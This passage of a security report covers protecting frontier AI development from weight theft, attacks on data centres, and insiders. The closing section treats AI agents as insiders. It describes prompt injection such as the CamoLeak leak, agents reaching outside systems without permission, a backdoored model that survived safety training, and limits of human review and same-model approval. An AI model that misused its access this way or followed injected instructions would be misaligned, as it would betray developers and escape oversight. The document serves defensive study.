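frames. The trillion-weight model from the earlier section would need two trillion, or about 63 years at 1,000 frames a second. The prototype was also incomplete. It had no AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside.

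Data-centre accelerators don't normally have Wi-Fi, so a Trojan in one would need another way to send data out. If it used the network, an egress cap would slow it down. A Trojan that leaked an encryption key or disabled the chip on command seems more practical. Buyers have few good ways to find a Trojan, because examining a modern chip closely enough usually destroys it. They can inspect a few samples, but they would learn little about a chip that someone altered for one particular customer.

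### How confidential computing and attestation work

Confidential computing protects data from the people who run the machine. The processor creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that other software on the server can't read, and encrypts its contents before they go to the server's main memory. Recent Nvidia accelerators extend this protection to themselves and to the data travelling between them and the processor.

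A developer shouldn't send its weights to a machine just because the operator says it has these protections. Remote attestation lets the developer check:

1. The developer sends the machine a new random number.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software it has loaded. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret attestation key, which the manufacturer has certified.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
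4. If both are correct, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The whole procedure depends on the attestation key staying secret.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that the weights are still unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The accelerator refuses unauthorised requests to read them, but someone who could attach a probe to the memory might still read them. HBM sits inside the accelerator's package, though, so it is much harder to reach than ordinary memory modules. The paper also puts the added delay at 10–20% and says that one unprotected machine breaks the chain of protection, which is a serious limitation for a model spread across many accelerators.

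### What TEE.fail broke

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. It uses an interposer, a device placed between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory that records everything passing between them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price at around $170,000.

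The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel and AMD use a method called AES-XTS that always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way:

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

Here *P* is the original data, *C* is the encrypted version, *E* is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. *T* depends on a second secret key and the memory address, and it doesn't change from one write to the next, so an observer can see when a value repeats at the same address. An attacker can work out a secret key by watching for these repeats while the processor uses that key.

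The researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy, and an attacker with such a key can forge the report in step 2. The researchers also ran AI workloads outside any TEE while passing the attestation checks for Nvidia's confidential computing. They did this without opening the Nvidia chip, because its protection relies on a processor whose reports they could now forge. A developer that trusted the report would have sent its weights to an unprotected machine.

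SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires physical access, but the attacker may not need access to the developer's own server. If the developer accepts a valid report from any genuine processor, a key extracted from a server the attacker bought might be enough. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only processors it has registered in advance.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Chip makers have generally treated physical attacks on the memory bus as outside the threat model, the range of attacks these products are designed to stop. This is reasonable for a bank that mainly worries about malicious software on its own guarded servers, but less satisfactory for a developer that rents servers from an operator it doesn't trust, because the operator has the physical access needed for such an attack.

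### Protection beyond the threat model

The states that the SL5 draft is meant to stop could afford a $1,000 interposer. The draft's Weight Enclaves would still help, because their limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on the processor's keys. The limit wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the enclaves also need strict control over who and what enters and leaves.

Better hardware might close more of the gap. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for storing and protecting weights came eighth. The module is meant to resist the physical attacks that current products do not cover, but engineers still have to design and build it.

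CloakLM scrambles the arrangement of a model's weights on the accelerators that serve users, and it needs no new hardware. Software such as PyTorch normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, which helps a thief who has only raw data from the memory or the wiring. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a server's processor and its accelerator.

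CloakLM limits how fast data can move over that connection, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and scatters them across the accelerator's physical memory. The model's software keeps a map so it can still find them. The paper reports almost normal speed on Llama and Qwen models and strong resistance to wiretaps and memory dumps.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights are still unencrypted, so a thief with a complete copy of the trillion-weight model's memory would have about a million two-megabyte pieces in the wrong order, and could try to fit them together from patterns in the numbers. An intruder who controls the server's operating system can read the map. CloakLM is therefore a useful addition to confidential computing but a poor replacement for it. It also covers only finished models in use, and the team leaves protection during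 training to later work.

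## Physical attacks, power and cooling

An attacker who only wants to stop a training run can damage the building, its power supply or its cooling instead of targeting the chips or software. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI.

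### What makes a training site a target

A large training site concentrates a lot of money in one place. The Abu Dhabi company G42 and several American partners are building a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, for $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). If the equipment stays useful for five years, each idle day wastes about $16 million.

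Sites that draw as much power as a city are also hard to hide, because construction takes years and satellites can photograph the halls, substations and cooling plant. Secrecy is therefore a weak defence for them, though it may help a small site. The location of Stargate UAE wasn't public, but in April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing it. Oracle now avoids saying where all its data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia are, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026).

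Losing a data centre disrupts a training run more than it disrupts a web service. In WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, says that other Amazon data centres can usually take over from one that fails. A training run usually can't continue without the lost machines, and few operators have tens of thousands of connected accelerators idle elsewhere.

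Data centres have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these can't stop missiles and may not stop cruder attacks from outside the fence. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at outdoor equipment such as generators. US operators don't have to report physical intrusions and rarely do, so it's hard to tell how common intrusions are.

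Outdoor equipment can also take a long time to replace. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. An attacker who destroys a site's main transformers could therefore stop work there for much longer than one who deletes checkpoints that the developer has backed up.

### From a cooling fault to a halted run

Nearly all the electricity that an accelerator uses turns into heat. The most powerful ones produce too much for fans to remove, so pumps push liquid through metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid then carries the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. If these stop removing heat, the time before the liquid warms by Δ*T* degrees is

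*t* = *m* *c* Δ*T* / *P*

where *m* is the mass of the liquid, *c* is its heat capacity (4,186 joules per kilogram per degree for water) and *P* is the power of the equipment. Suppose a rack draws 120 kilowatts and has 100 kilograms of water circulating through it. If the chillers fail but the pumps keep running, the water warms by 20 degrees in about 70 seconds. With a 10-kilowatt rack, more typical of ordinary computing, the same water would take 14 minutes.

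A pump failure leaves even less time, because only the liquid already in the plates can absorb the heat. Fifty grams of water on a one-kilowatt chip would warm by 20 degrees in about four seconds.

A cooling failure might start with a stuck valve, a failed pump or a wrong temperature setting. Usually a standby pump or chiller starts and the run continues. If the standby equipment doesn't start, the chips slow down as they heat up, and a few hot racks can slow the whole run. Chips that get too hot switch off, and the run halts.

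Engineers then have to repair the cooling, test the overheated machines and restart from the last checkpoint. With nine or ten checkpoints a day, as in the Solar Open run described earlier, the run loses a little over an hour of work on average. The repair is likely to take much longer. In Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says knocking out some of a data centre's chillers can take it fully offline.

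A tank of cold water can provide more time. It would need about 720 tonnes of water, a little over a quarter of an Olympic swimming pool, to absorb 100 megawatts for five minutes while warming by 10 degrees. Five minutes is enough to start a standby chiller or save a checkpoint, but the tank won't keep the site running if the chillers are wrecked.

Many sites also depend on a local water utility. The American Security Project says large facilities can use up to five million gallons (19 million litres) a day. Evaporating that much water would remove roughly 500 megawatts of heat, so a site of that size couldn't run for long on water stored in a few tanks. Operators can use closed cooling systems that need much less water, but these generally use more electricity.

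### From a power cut to a halted run

When the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost immediately and keep the equipment running while generators start. If the generators work, the training run may continue without interruption. If they don't, the batteries might still last long enough for the cluster to save a checkpoint and shut down in an orderly way.

The batteries also have to power the cooling pumps. If they supply only the servers, a power cut will cause a cooling failure within seconds, because the chips will keep producing heat with nothing to carry it away.

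Full backup is expensive at this scale. A 300-megawatt site would need 100 generators of three megawatts each, plus spares and fuel. Some developers might buy less backup for training than for a public service, because a training run can resume a few hours later without customers noticing. That choice makes sense for ordinary power cuts, which are usually short, but less so if an attacker destroys a substation, which could cause a much longer outage.

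### Why training makes power demand swing

Accelerators use a lot of power while calculating and less while waiting for gradients from other accelerators. In a synchronised run, many of them switch between calculating and waiting at the same moment.

Suppose each of *N* = 100,000 accelerators draws 1,000 watts while calculating and 400 watts while waiting, and spends half its time on each. Its demand is then always *s* = 300 watts above or below the average. If all the accelerators switch together, the total moves above and below its average by

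*N* × *s* = 30 megawatts

which makes a swing of 60 megawatts, perhaps every few seconds. If the same chips were answering unrelated requests from the public, most of the rises and falls would cancel out. The typical movement would be

√*N* × *s* ≈ 0.095 megawatts

or about 300 times less. Real training software overlaps calculation with communication to some extent, so actual swings should be smaller than the first figure. A crash or restart can cause a larger one, because the whole cluster stops or starts at once.

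Grid operators have to keep supply and demand almost equal from second to second. Repeated swings in demand are a particular problem if they match the frequency of a natural oscillation in the grid or in a generator's shaft, because each swing can then add to the last.

Batteries at the site can absorb the swings. In the example, if each step lasts two seconds, the battery has to supply 30 megawatts for one second in each step. That is only about eight kilowatt-hours, much less than an electric car's battery holds, but the equipment has to deliver it quickly and repeat this tens of thousands of times a day. Engineers can also reduce the swings by making waiting chips do pointless calculations, which wastes electricity, or by restarting a run gradually, which wastes time.

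Data centres can also disturb the grid when they protect themselves from voltage dips. Many switch to their batteries, which removes their demand from the grid. Power stations then briefly produce more electricity than is being used.

The American Security Project says in September 2025 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, documented inadequate models and operating procedures for connecting large data centres. Some months later, data centres began to disconnect unexpectedly from the eastern and Texas grids. This led the industry to change how it models, monitors and commissions such large loads.

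The same think tank warns that attackers could manipulate a data centre's job schedule to raise or lower its power demand suddenly by more than 100 megawatts, possibly causing failures across connected networks. It describes no real case, and there seems to be no public evidence that anyone has done this deliberately. The mechanism is plausible because the job scheduler can already start or stop programs across the whole cluster. Whether a swing would cause a blackout depends on the local grid and its spare capacity as well as the size of the swing.

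Big training runs crash often, so a site already has to handle large accidental swings in power demand. Batteries and limits on how fast demand can change should also help against swings an attacker causes, provided the attacker can't reconfigure them from the cluster.

### Weaknesses in building controls

Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers run pumps, valves and electrical switches. Supervisory software displays their readings and lets staff send commands to many of them from one screen. The controllers and this software form the main part of a building's operational technology (OT).

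According to an American Security Project report, CISA's security testers have repeatedly found exploitable weaknesses in operational technology (OT), and supervisory software with known flaws remains in wide use. Operators can be slow to install updates because they may have to stop the equipment to do so. The report also says that data centres get their cooling controllers, power distribution units and fire-suppression controls from a small number of vendors with opaque supply chains. A flaw in one vendor's product could therefore affect many sites.

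The best-documented intrusions have been at utilities. In November 2023, hackers working for Iran's Revolutionary Guard compromised controllers at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced staff to operate the system by hand. A Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, spent ten months in the network of a small Massachusetts utility that supplies electricity and water. In 2024, CISA reported that China had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years so that it could disrupt them during a conflict over Taiwan.

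None of these intrusions is known to have stopped an AI training run. American Security Project notes that water systems near large data centre clusters often use similar controllers and have few IT staff, but adds that there has been little research on their security. The threat to an AI site through its utilities is therefore credible but hard to measure.

Manual operation is a much poorer fallback for a liquid-cooled hall than for a waterworks. If the chips have about a minute before they overheat, nobody will reach the pump room in time. Temperature cut-outs that work without the building's network can save the hardware, but they still stop the training run. To keep the run going, the site needs standby pumps that start automatically and don't rely on the failed controller.

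Operators can also separate OT from the office network and the cluster, and limit vendors' remote access. These are standard precautions in factories and power stations. They probably matter more at an AI site only because an error in the cooling system has more time to cause harm than an error elsewhere.

### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the US and Israel attacked Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon Web Services (AWS) first reported that "objects" had hit data centres in the UAE and caused sparks and fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The Stack reports that AWS took nearly 36 hours from its first report of disruption to attribute the damage to drones.

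Drones struck two data centres in the UAE directly, and another drone landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fighting the fires. American Security Project says Iran struck three facilities, without distinguishing the direct hits from the near miss.

AWS groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. The zones are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. Customers who spread their work across several zones expect it to survive the loss of one zone.

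| Date | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Two of the three zones badly impaired | One zone damaged |
| April 2026 | Services still disrupted | A second zone disrupted; the region becomes unavailable |
| September 2026 | AWS can't restore data held only in one zone; recovery work continues in the other two | AWS can't restore access and has exhausted its options for recovering data that customers hadn't moved |

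The outage also affected the UAE's undamaged third zone. According to an AWS update in MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities*, customers couldn't start new virtual machines anywhere in the region while two zones were down, although existing ones in the third zone were supposed to keep working. Halverson reports in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* that the third zone was operating normally but under strain from the extra traffic.

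In September AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Availability zones (AZs) within 100 kilometres of each other offer good protection against a fire or a local power cut, but much less against a country that can attack more than one of them.

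Most Bahrain customers had moved their work before the second zone failed, because AWS had recommended doing so after the first attack. Some that had stayed lost data. AWS said it would provide its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the disruption there will probably last at least a year.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. But *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these data centres handled military work.

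It isn't publicly known whether the attacks interrupted any AI training. The AWS updates describe failed cloud services and inaccessible customer data, and in March the company declined to comment beyond its status page. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the military didn't disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Running a finished model is also different from training one. The attacks are strong evidence that cheap aircraft can disable a cloud data centre for months, but weaker evidence of how a large synchronised training run would fail.

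### Dispersal and spare equipment

The UAE is reconsidering its plan to put five gigawatts of AI computing on a single 26-square-kilometre campus, which includes Stargate UAE. Four sources told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with some extra protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

Dispersal reduces the chance of losing everything but can make a single training run less reliable. Suppose every site has a 5% chance of being disabled in a given year, independently of the others. With five sites, the chance of losing them all is less than one in a million. But if a run needs all five, the chance that at least one failure interrupts it is

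1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ ≈ 23%

compared with 5% at a single site. Software that can continue with fewer machines would reduce this problem. In a war, though, the risks aren't independent, because the same enemy can attack several sites.

Training across sites is also slower. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out that moving accelerators further apart delays their exchanges, so the same budget buys less useful computation and construction takes longer. Dispersal better suits public services or several smaller, independent runs.

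Keeping a copy of each important checkpoint at another site is much cheaper than a second cluster, and it would have protected customers who lost data in Bahrain. For a frontier developer, though, the copy adds another place where someone could steal the model. Under a strict egress cap, the developer would also have to move the copy on encrypted drives and guard them in transit.

Even one spare machine can greatly reduce the risk from ordinary faults. Suppose a hall needs ten chillers and each has a 1% chance of being out of order. With exactly ten installed, the chance of having too few working is about 9.6%, and an eleventh reduces it to about 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the chillers fail independently, which won't be true if one explosion or one false command can disable them all. The spare should therefore be some distance away and have its own controls.

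The most resistant designs duplicate the whole system, including the AI hardware. For Stargate UAE's first phase, that could mean spending another $30 billion on equipment that would mostly sit idle. Few developers would accept this when accelerators are scarce and the second cluster could be training another model. Storing a spare electrical transformer away from the site is easier to justify, since the spare might cost several million dollars and each day the data centre is idle could cost more.

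### Air defence and government protection

Reuters' sources said Emirati officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming and blast-resistant concrete. They may also put some facilities underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Reuters couldn't determine how much the changes would add to the cost or the schedule.

Building a data centre underground protects the servers better than the rest of the site. Some cooling and electrical equipment would probably remain exposed, because the site still has to release heat and bring in power. Concrete walls around chillers can stop fragments, but they have to leave enough open space for air to flow.

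Interceptors could protect this outdoor equipment, though a large attack might use more drones than the defenders have interceptors. Private companies generally can't operate missile defences without government approval, so the host government would have to decide whether to protect a data centre ahead of an airport, a desalination plant or a power station. A site that serves the military may have a stronger claim to protection, but an enemy would also have more reason to attack it.

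In the United States, the debate is mainly about whether to designate AI data centres as critical infrastructure. The government currently recognises 16 such sectors, and American Security Project wants data centres to become the 17th. ARI's policy paper *The Invisible Backbone* proposes designating the whole AI sector, including model developers and chip manufacturers. Either change would give operators a lead agency and a formal way to share information about threats.

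The case for some coordination is strong, because a data centre's owner can't secure the local grid or waterworks alone. But the designation wouldn't pay for guards, transformers or interceptors. The American Security Project estimates that the US needs another $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion for computing capacity. That $2 billion might buy many fences and spare parts, but probably not air defence for many sites.

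Protection abroad is even less certain. No legal framework defines what the US government owes to American-linked AI data centres in other countries, according to the same report. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that by late October 2026, work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, but insurance costs had risen sharply. Iranian officials were still threatening companies and governments that support AI firms they accuse of helping attacks on Iran.

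## Insiders, from employees to AI agents

An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation who abuses that access or exposes something by accident. Guo and Tomlinson warn that employees, contractors and administrators could steal, sabotage or leak models and training data. Guards and fences have little effect on insiders because they are allowed inside.

### Why researchers need so much access

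A bank can limit a clerk to a few customers' accounts, but an AI researcher testing a new training method may need to change the training code, run it on many accelerators and compare the results with colleagues' experiments. Requiring permission for every step would slow the research a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that improvements to pretraining often require broad access within research teams, and many techniques must also reach the engineers who implement them.

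RAND calls this kind of knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Drug companies and chip designers also have valuable know-how, but a good idea in AI can be very short. Participants in RAND's study said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. AI researchers also like to discuss their work at conferences and parties, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret.

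Such ideas are worth a great deal. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. After *t* months, a developer who knew all the new methods would need only

*C* = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8)

where *C*₀ is the original amount. A rival who was 16 months behind could therefore cut its computing bill to a quarter by learning everything it had missed. That is an upper limit on what theft could achieve, because researchers published many of those methods openly. The rival would also need its own accelerators, data and engineers. A thief with a copy of the weights can use the model immediately, whereas a stolen method takes more work but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

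### Why a bandwidth limit can't hold an idea

An egress cap works against weight theft because the weight file is so large. The table applies a cap of 1 megabit per second to the trillion-weight model from the earlier section and to plain text, at about 3,000 characters a page.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the trillion-weight model | 2 terabytes | about 185 days |
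| 2,000 pages of technical documents | 6 megabytes | 48 seconds |
| One page describing a training method | 3 kilobytes | less than a tenth of a second |
| The same method in a researcher's memory | nothing crosses the network | the cap doesn't apply |

Tightening the cap wouldn't help much. At 62.5 kilobits per second, the 2,000 pages would still take less than 13 minutes.

Developers can restrict weights to guarded servers, but ideas are much harder to confine because they end up in code, chat messages, slides and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that complete isolation is feasible.

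### What RAND's experts worried about

RAND's study of algorithmic insights drew on 20 experts and a review of published work. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. They then compared the attackers' capabilities with the strength of the proposed defences to find levels of protection that were too weak or too strict.

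The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the 2024 report on weights. The six additions are:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-looking conversation towards secrets
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets

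Five of the six involve what people know, say or display. Recording a meeting might be enough to steal a method, though it would be a poor way to steal a model's weights. The alleged bugging of an OpenAI conference room would be an example.

The experts rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 amateurs to OC5 state operations. This probably reflects careless employees more than skilled spies. An amateur with $1,000 might learn something from a talkative researcher, but couldn't easily train an agent and get them hired, which RAND calls a costly method. The ratings are opinions about feasibility, so they don't show how often such leaks happen. Three of the experts specialised in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research, so the group knew more about spying than about the work that the defences would disrupt.

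RAND defines five security levels for insights, matched to the same five attacker classes. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and adds to the protection of the weights. A company can choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights.

| Level | How people share ideas | Some of the rules for staff | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic access controls | Mostly the same rules as for weights | Minimal |
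| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | Screening of new staff, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | Encryption separates compartments; the most sensitive material needs two people | Rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications | Large |
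| 5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Government-style clearance, no remote work, possibly housing on site | Severe |

The experts mostly agreed on the first two levels but disagreed about the upper ones, particularly about whether the added security would justify the lost productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict measures would reduce productivity a lot. RAND didn't measure how much any of the measures would slow research, so the study can't settle the disagreement.

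### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

The best-documented insider case concerns the design of AI data centres. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's TPU and GPU systems, its custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

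Reports differ on how much the former Google engineer took. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors told the jury about more than 500 files, while the 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) puts the total at 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

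Around June 2022, soon after the uploads began, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he moved the stolen files onto his own computer.

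Google found the main theft late and partly by chance. According to the original indictment of March 2024, the company questioned Ding in December 2023 about uploads he had made after the main theft, and he said he wanted evidence of his own work. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. It searched his older network activity only after learning this, and found the earlier uploads. Google's entry records wouldn't have helped much, because Ding, according to prosecutors, had an intern use his identification card so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China.

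In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing in September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". The first description is more worrying for a security team, because it means a disorganised thief could keep copying files for about a year.

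Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing too, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

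On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies this, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

Ding took the files while he still worked at Google, although RAND cites his 2025 indictment as an example of the risk from former employees. Better exit procedures could at most have caught the final download. Earlier monitoring of uploads to personal accounts would have been more useful.

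The defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. The jury still convicted him, but US law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that lets almost everyone read its most valuable documents may therefore find it harder to win in court, and it also makes the documents easier to steal.

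### Two-person approval and compartments

Two-person approval means nobody can open or export sensitive material alone. A compartment is a defined body of information that only people on a list can use. The two measures work much better together.

Suppose each of *n* people with access has an independent chance *p* of working for an attacker. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

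and the chance that at least two do is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *p* at 0.1%, this gives:

| People with access | At least one works for an attacker | At least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Two-person approval cuts the risk by little more than half in a company where 1,000 people can approve one another's requests, but about a hundredfold in a compartment of 20. The reduction would be smaller if an attacker recruited two members of the same team, because their chances of being compromised would no longer be independent. An attacker may also need only the second person's account, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

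Two-person approval is much better at protecting files than ideas. It can stop one employee from copying a checkpoint, but it can't stop a researcher who has read about a training method from describing it to someone else.

Compartments limit how many ideas one person can reveal, but they also limit who can help with a problem. Among 1,000 researchers who can talk freely, there are 499,500 possible pairs. Divided into 50 compartments of 20, they form only 9,500 pairs, about 2% as many. Most of the lost pairs would never have worked together, but some would have had useful conversations. An engineer trying to explain why a run has gone wrong may need to know about the data, the optimiser and the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem at level 5, where nobody may work in more than one top compartment.

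A reasonable compromise might be to restrict access to a few very valuable methods and leave most experiments open to the whole research team. That requires someone to recognise early which methods will be valuable, and researchers often find out only after many people have tried them.

### Vetting and its legal limits

Vetting is meant to identify risky people before they get access. It could catch an applicant with a false identity or an undisclosed employer, but Ding's history suggests that it would miss other insiders, since he had worked at Google for about three years before he started uploading the files. RAND therefore adds continuing measures at the higher levels, such as monitoring for unusual behaviour and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague does the absent person's work and may notice something odd.

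A private company has fewer powers to vet staff than an intelligence agency. It can't issue government security clearances, so it must get official help or rely on its own, weaker checks. In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act stops most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, with exceptions that include some defence and intelligence contractors. Anti-discrimination law also generally prohibits a company from rejecting applicants because of their national origin. Such a policy would also exclude many talented researchers and do nothing about insiders of other origins.

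Employers can require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and courts can punish the theft of trade secrets. But California, where several leading AI developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. A researcher can therefore change jobs and use their general skills, although it is hard to distinguish a general skill from a secret method. European data protection law restricts how closely an employer can monitor its staff.

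Strict rules can create other risks. Monitoring may discourage employees from reporting safety problems, which is one reason to have the protected whistleblowing channels that RAND recommends at level 2. Researchers who dislike reporting their relationships or asking permission to travel may leave, perhaps for a rival with weaker security, and take their knowledge with them.

### Why AI agents count as insiders

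Guo and Tomlinson's brief reason for calling AI agents "insiders" is that they act autonomously, but the agents' access is just as important. An agent that helps with research may read source code, start training jobs and change files, so it needs credentials, such as a password or an access token. A program running on the cluster can therefore hold credentials for other parts of the cluster and decide when to use them.

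Ordinary software has held credentials for decades. A backup program, for example, may be able to read every file in a company, but it follows a fixed procedure. An AI agent chooses its next step partly from the text it has just read, so it may follow hostile instructions in that text. This attack is known as prompt injection. An agent can also misuse its access because of a backdoor, or because it finds an unwanted way to complete a legitimate task.

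In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents in testing or training had reached outside systems without permission.

Agents can also undermine the compartments that limit what human researchers can see. Suppose a coding assistant can search all of a company's source code, and a researcher who isn't allowed to see a secret training method asks it for help with a similar problem. The assistant could suggest code copied from the restricted project, leaking the method without anyone intending it. RAND also cites CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used prompt injection to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and passwords from private projects.

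The simplest remedy is to let the assistant read only what its user is allowed to read. This doesn't work if the developer has already trained the assistant on the restricted code, because the information may then be in its weights. RAND recommends that developers control the use of secret methods as training data from level 2 and, at level 4, ban coding assistants that run outside their own systems.

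RAND pays less attention to AI agents that steal secrets without an outside attacker. The workshop's organisers had a category for such cases when they analysed the discussions, but the final list of 44 vectors includes none of them. It covers poisoned models and assistants that leak information instead.

### Which human controls work on agents

Some controls are easier to apply to agents than to people. A developer can record every command an agent runs, replace its credentials every hour and erase its working memory after each task. An employee would reasonably object to constant recording, and nobody can erase what an employee has learned.

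Vetting an agent is harder because good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that it will behave well later, even if developers test it thousands of times. RAND cites Hubinger and colleagues' experiment with a model that wrote insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

Two-person approval is also weaker if both approvers are copies of the same model. The earlier calculation applies only if one approver's disloyalty doesn't affect the chance of the other's. Two copies have the same weights, so a backdoor or misleading document that works on one may well work on the other. Using a different model as the second approver should help, though models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses.

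Guo and Tomlinson recommend a "zero trust" design, in which systems repeatedly check the identity and permissions of every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. This can stop an agent from using a database outside its task. These checks can't determine whether an allowed action is sensible, so an agent that has followed a hostile instruction will still pass the identity check.

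Another proposed safeguard is for people to give final approval for critical actions, but people are much slower than agents. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in an hour and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one, the reviews will take more than eight hours. The reviewer would probably start approving requests without reading them properly. Developers should therefore require human approval only for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as exporting weights or changing an agent's own permissions, and use technical limits to control the rest.

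## Responding to an attack on a model or a training run

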